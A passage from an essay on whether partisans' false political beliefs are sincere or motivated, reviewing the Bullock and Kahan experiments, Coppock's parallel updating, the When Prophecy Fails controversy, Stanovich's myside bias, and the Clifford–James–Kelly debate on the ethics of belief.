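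Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap between the parties' factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real". Caplan welcomed the same experiments as evidence for his theory in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition*. If he is right, the participants sincerely believed the answer that flattered their side until money gave them a reason to reconsider, whereas if they were only cheering, they had known the truth, or known that they didn't know it, all along.

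The payments can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict a smaller gap. An appeal alone also worked, which favours cheering because the appeal offered no money for correct answers. But an appeal might also prompt people to think harder. Researchers could instead secretly record which facts people use in a decision that matters to them, such as whether to take out a loan, before anyone mentions politics or accuracy. Someone who had been cheering should already use the right figure.

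### Whether skilled reasoners are more partisan

If partisans use reasoning to defend their beliefs, those who reason well might defend them better. Kahan and colleagues tested this in a 2013 paper, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They measured how well 1,111 American adults handled numbers, then showed some of them results from an imaginary skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
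|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the patients who used the cream (223 of 298) and 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128), so patients did better without it. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. Most people got the problem wrong, and numerate people did better whatever their politics.

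Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Kahan's team also swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the correct answer favoured the ban in only one of the two versions.

People were now more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among less numerate participants and about 45 among the most numerate. Kahan's *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* makes a similar claim about science in general, that the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are the most polarised on issues tied to group identity.

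Later studies have cast doubt on the numeracy result. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues committed to their analysis plan in advance and did not reliably reproduce the extra polarisation among numerate people. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

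Even the original result can be explained without supposing that people were protecting an identity. Suppose a numerate woman already thinks, on reasonable evidence, that gun bans reduce crime. She moves on if a quick look at the table seems to confirm this, but if it seems to show the opposite, she suspects that she has misread it, does the division and finds the right answer. She would probably also check a table that seemed to show that smoking prevents cancer. A less numerate person may be just as surprised, but checking helps him less because he doesn't know which calculation to do. The numerate would then differ more by party than the less numerate simply because they began with different priors.

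Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand pointed out that different priors can look like motivated reasoning. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), they measured people's beliefs about partisan questions, gave them signals of known reliability and measured the beliefs again. They could then compare each person's new belief with the one Bayes' rule required, given her initial belief. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to Bayes' rule, and the study found little sign that analytic thinking increased political bias.

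### Moving in the same direction

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and found none that strengthened the false belief it was meant to correct. They were looking for the backfire effect that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported in 2010 among conservatives, who believed more strongly that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not.

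Alexander Coppock reached a more general conclusion in his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, based on many survey experiments. When people on opposite sides see the same information, both tend to move in its direction, by similar amounts. Suppose one person is 20% confident that a minimum wage reduces employment and another is 80% confident. They then see evidence that is twice as likely if it does. By Bayes' rule they should move to

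(2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 33%

(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 89%

They still disagree strongly, and an onlooker might think that neither had listened. Yet both have updated correctly.

The same may be true of beliefs about climate change. Philosophy Talk's *The Moral Costs of Climate Change* contrasts Kahan with the psychologist Michael Ranney, who holds that people become more willing to accept that global warming is happening when they learn the mechanism behind it. Their results are compatible, because Kahan's tests of climate knowledge didn't cover that mechanism.

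These experiments weaken the claim that partisans reject unwelcome evidence when they see it. They are less relevant to Caplan's voter, who never looks up the research on the death penalty, because the researchers chose what participants read. A person can respond sensibly to all the evidence she sees and stay wrong because of what she doesn't look at, as happened to the adults who avoided blocks in Liquin and Gopnik's game.

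### The flood that didn't come

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, tells a famous story of people who kept a belief after it was refuted. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had told her in messages that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

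Neither the saucer nor the flood came. Early that morning, Martin received a new message saying the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her committed followers then believed more firmly, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with the facts and try to reduce the conflict.

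In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its main claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's most important follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had sent the prophecy to editors and publishers, and according to the researchers' notes, members worked hard to win over visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to arrive. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the prophecy doesn't appear in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

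The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, went outside, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the light only after that. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

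Martin and the Laugheads did go on believing in contact with aliens. Aaron Gulyas, a historian quoted by The Debrief, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to this, and doubts that the study's flaws do much damage to dissonance theory. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), written by researchers who work on the theory, cites thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed in his divinity more strongly. A large replication in 2024 gave mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a larger effect when people are free to refuse, but the replication didn't find one.

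The prophecy therefore no longer provides good evidence that people hold on to a belief after the facts have plainly refuted it. The believers' behaviour is closer to Caplan's theory. They gave up a dated prediction that had brought them ridicule and legal trouble, and kept a vaguer belief that no particular day could disprove. Ordinary updating would also explain this, since a missed date is strong evidence against the prediction but much weaker evidence against aliens.

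### Intelligent people with irrational beliefs

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has found that intelligence test scores barely predict who favours their own side. In one experiment he ran with Richard West, American students read about a car that was much more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles. About 78% wanted to ban the car from American roads when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with higher scores on a college entrance exam were no less biased.

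Across his studies, this "myside bias" is almost unrelated to measured intelligence. Many participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's, so a weak relationship might be easy to miss. But the bias isn't confined to people with low scores.

Stanovich explains this by separating intelligence from rationality. He thinks intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when someone tells them to, for example how much they can hold in mind at once. Rationality also depends on whether they choose to question a comfortable conclusion. Its two parts are epistemic rationality, which is believing what the evidence supports, and instrumental rationality, which is choosing what serves one's goals. Stanovich calls a lack of rationality in someone of adequate intelligence "dysrationalia".

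On this view, the partisan who is wrong about tariffs may still be intelligent. Unlike the thermostat, she can update her beliefs on evidence, and she does so at work. She might do so on politics too if a test paid her for correct answers.

Caplan claims that accuracy about politics hardly matters to a voter, at least while she is thinking of herself. If he is right, she is using her effort sensibly, and calling her stupid would confuse her goals with ours. One could object that an intelligent person would use her abilities where they matter, but that objection works better against someone who, for example, cares deeply about the poor and supports a policy that hurts them because she never checked its effects. Like the short-sighted slot player, she fails by her own standard.

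Stanovich also thinks it can be reasonable to judge new evidence by what one already believes, as Bayes' rule requires, if those earlier beliefs came from evidence. He considers it a mistake if they are convictions adopted from one's group. The two cases can look identical to an observer, so Tappin and colleagues had to measure people's prior beliefs.

### Whether benefits can justify a belief

It is hard to say what is wrong with a false belief that does its holder no harm and makes her happier. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford answered in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." His example is a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe but talks himself out of his doubts. He sincerely comes to trust the ship, and collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford says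 the shipowner is guilty of their deaths, and would have been just as wrong if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

A voter's error, like the shipowner's, mostly harms other people. In the example of the candidate who is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote for the wrong one costs everyone together about $500 on average, and costs the voter less than a thousandth of a cent. The harm to others explains why she might be blameworthy even if she looks after her own interests perfectly well, but not why a harmless false belief would be wrong. Clifford argues that no belief is entirely harmless, because each careless one makes people more credulous, but that seems exaggerated for a hermit's opinion about the age of the Earth.

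The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that Clifford cared too much about avoiding error. People also want to believe truths, and someone who always waits for enough evidence will miss some of them. James allowed a person to believe beyond the evidence when she could seriously accept either of two beliefs, the choice between them is important and unavoidable, and the evidence can't settle it. Sometimes believing something helps make it true. A man who trusts that a new acquaintance likes him behaves warmly, and may make a friend he wouldn't have made by waiting for proof.

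James's conditions fit religious faith and friendship much better than most factual disputes in politics, so they help the partisan less than she might hope. She can learn a good deal from research about whether tariffs create jobs, and nothing forces her to have an opinion. She may have to vote, but she can vote for the policy she thinks is 55% likely to be better without convincing herself that it is certainly better.

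In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the researcher who re-examined the prophecy study) asked whether epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality applied to the goal of having true beliefs, as many philosophers had thought. If it is, someone without that goal would have no reason to believe what the evidence supports.

Kelly's counterexample is someone who hasn't seen a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. If a friend tells her the ending, she has a strong reason to believe it, even though believing it serves none of her goals and defeats one of them. She would have been sensible to cover her ears, but once she has heard the ending, her wish not to know it doesn't affect what the evidence supports.

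Defenders of the goal-based view can reply that she still has a general goal of believing truths, but that her wish about the film outweighs it. But most people don't seem to have a goal that covers every trivial truth, such as how many blades of grass are in a neighbour's lawn. If someone counted the blades and told them the total, they would still have a reason to believe it. Kelly's argument seems right about this, although it doesn't explain why evidence gives people a reason to believe something when they don't care about the answer.

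If Kelly is right, the fact that a wrong vote does a voter little harm can give her a good reason not to spend her evening reading about tariffs. But it gives her no reason to think that tariffs create jobs. If she comes across good evidence that they don't, she should become less confident that they do, however much she enjoys the belief.
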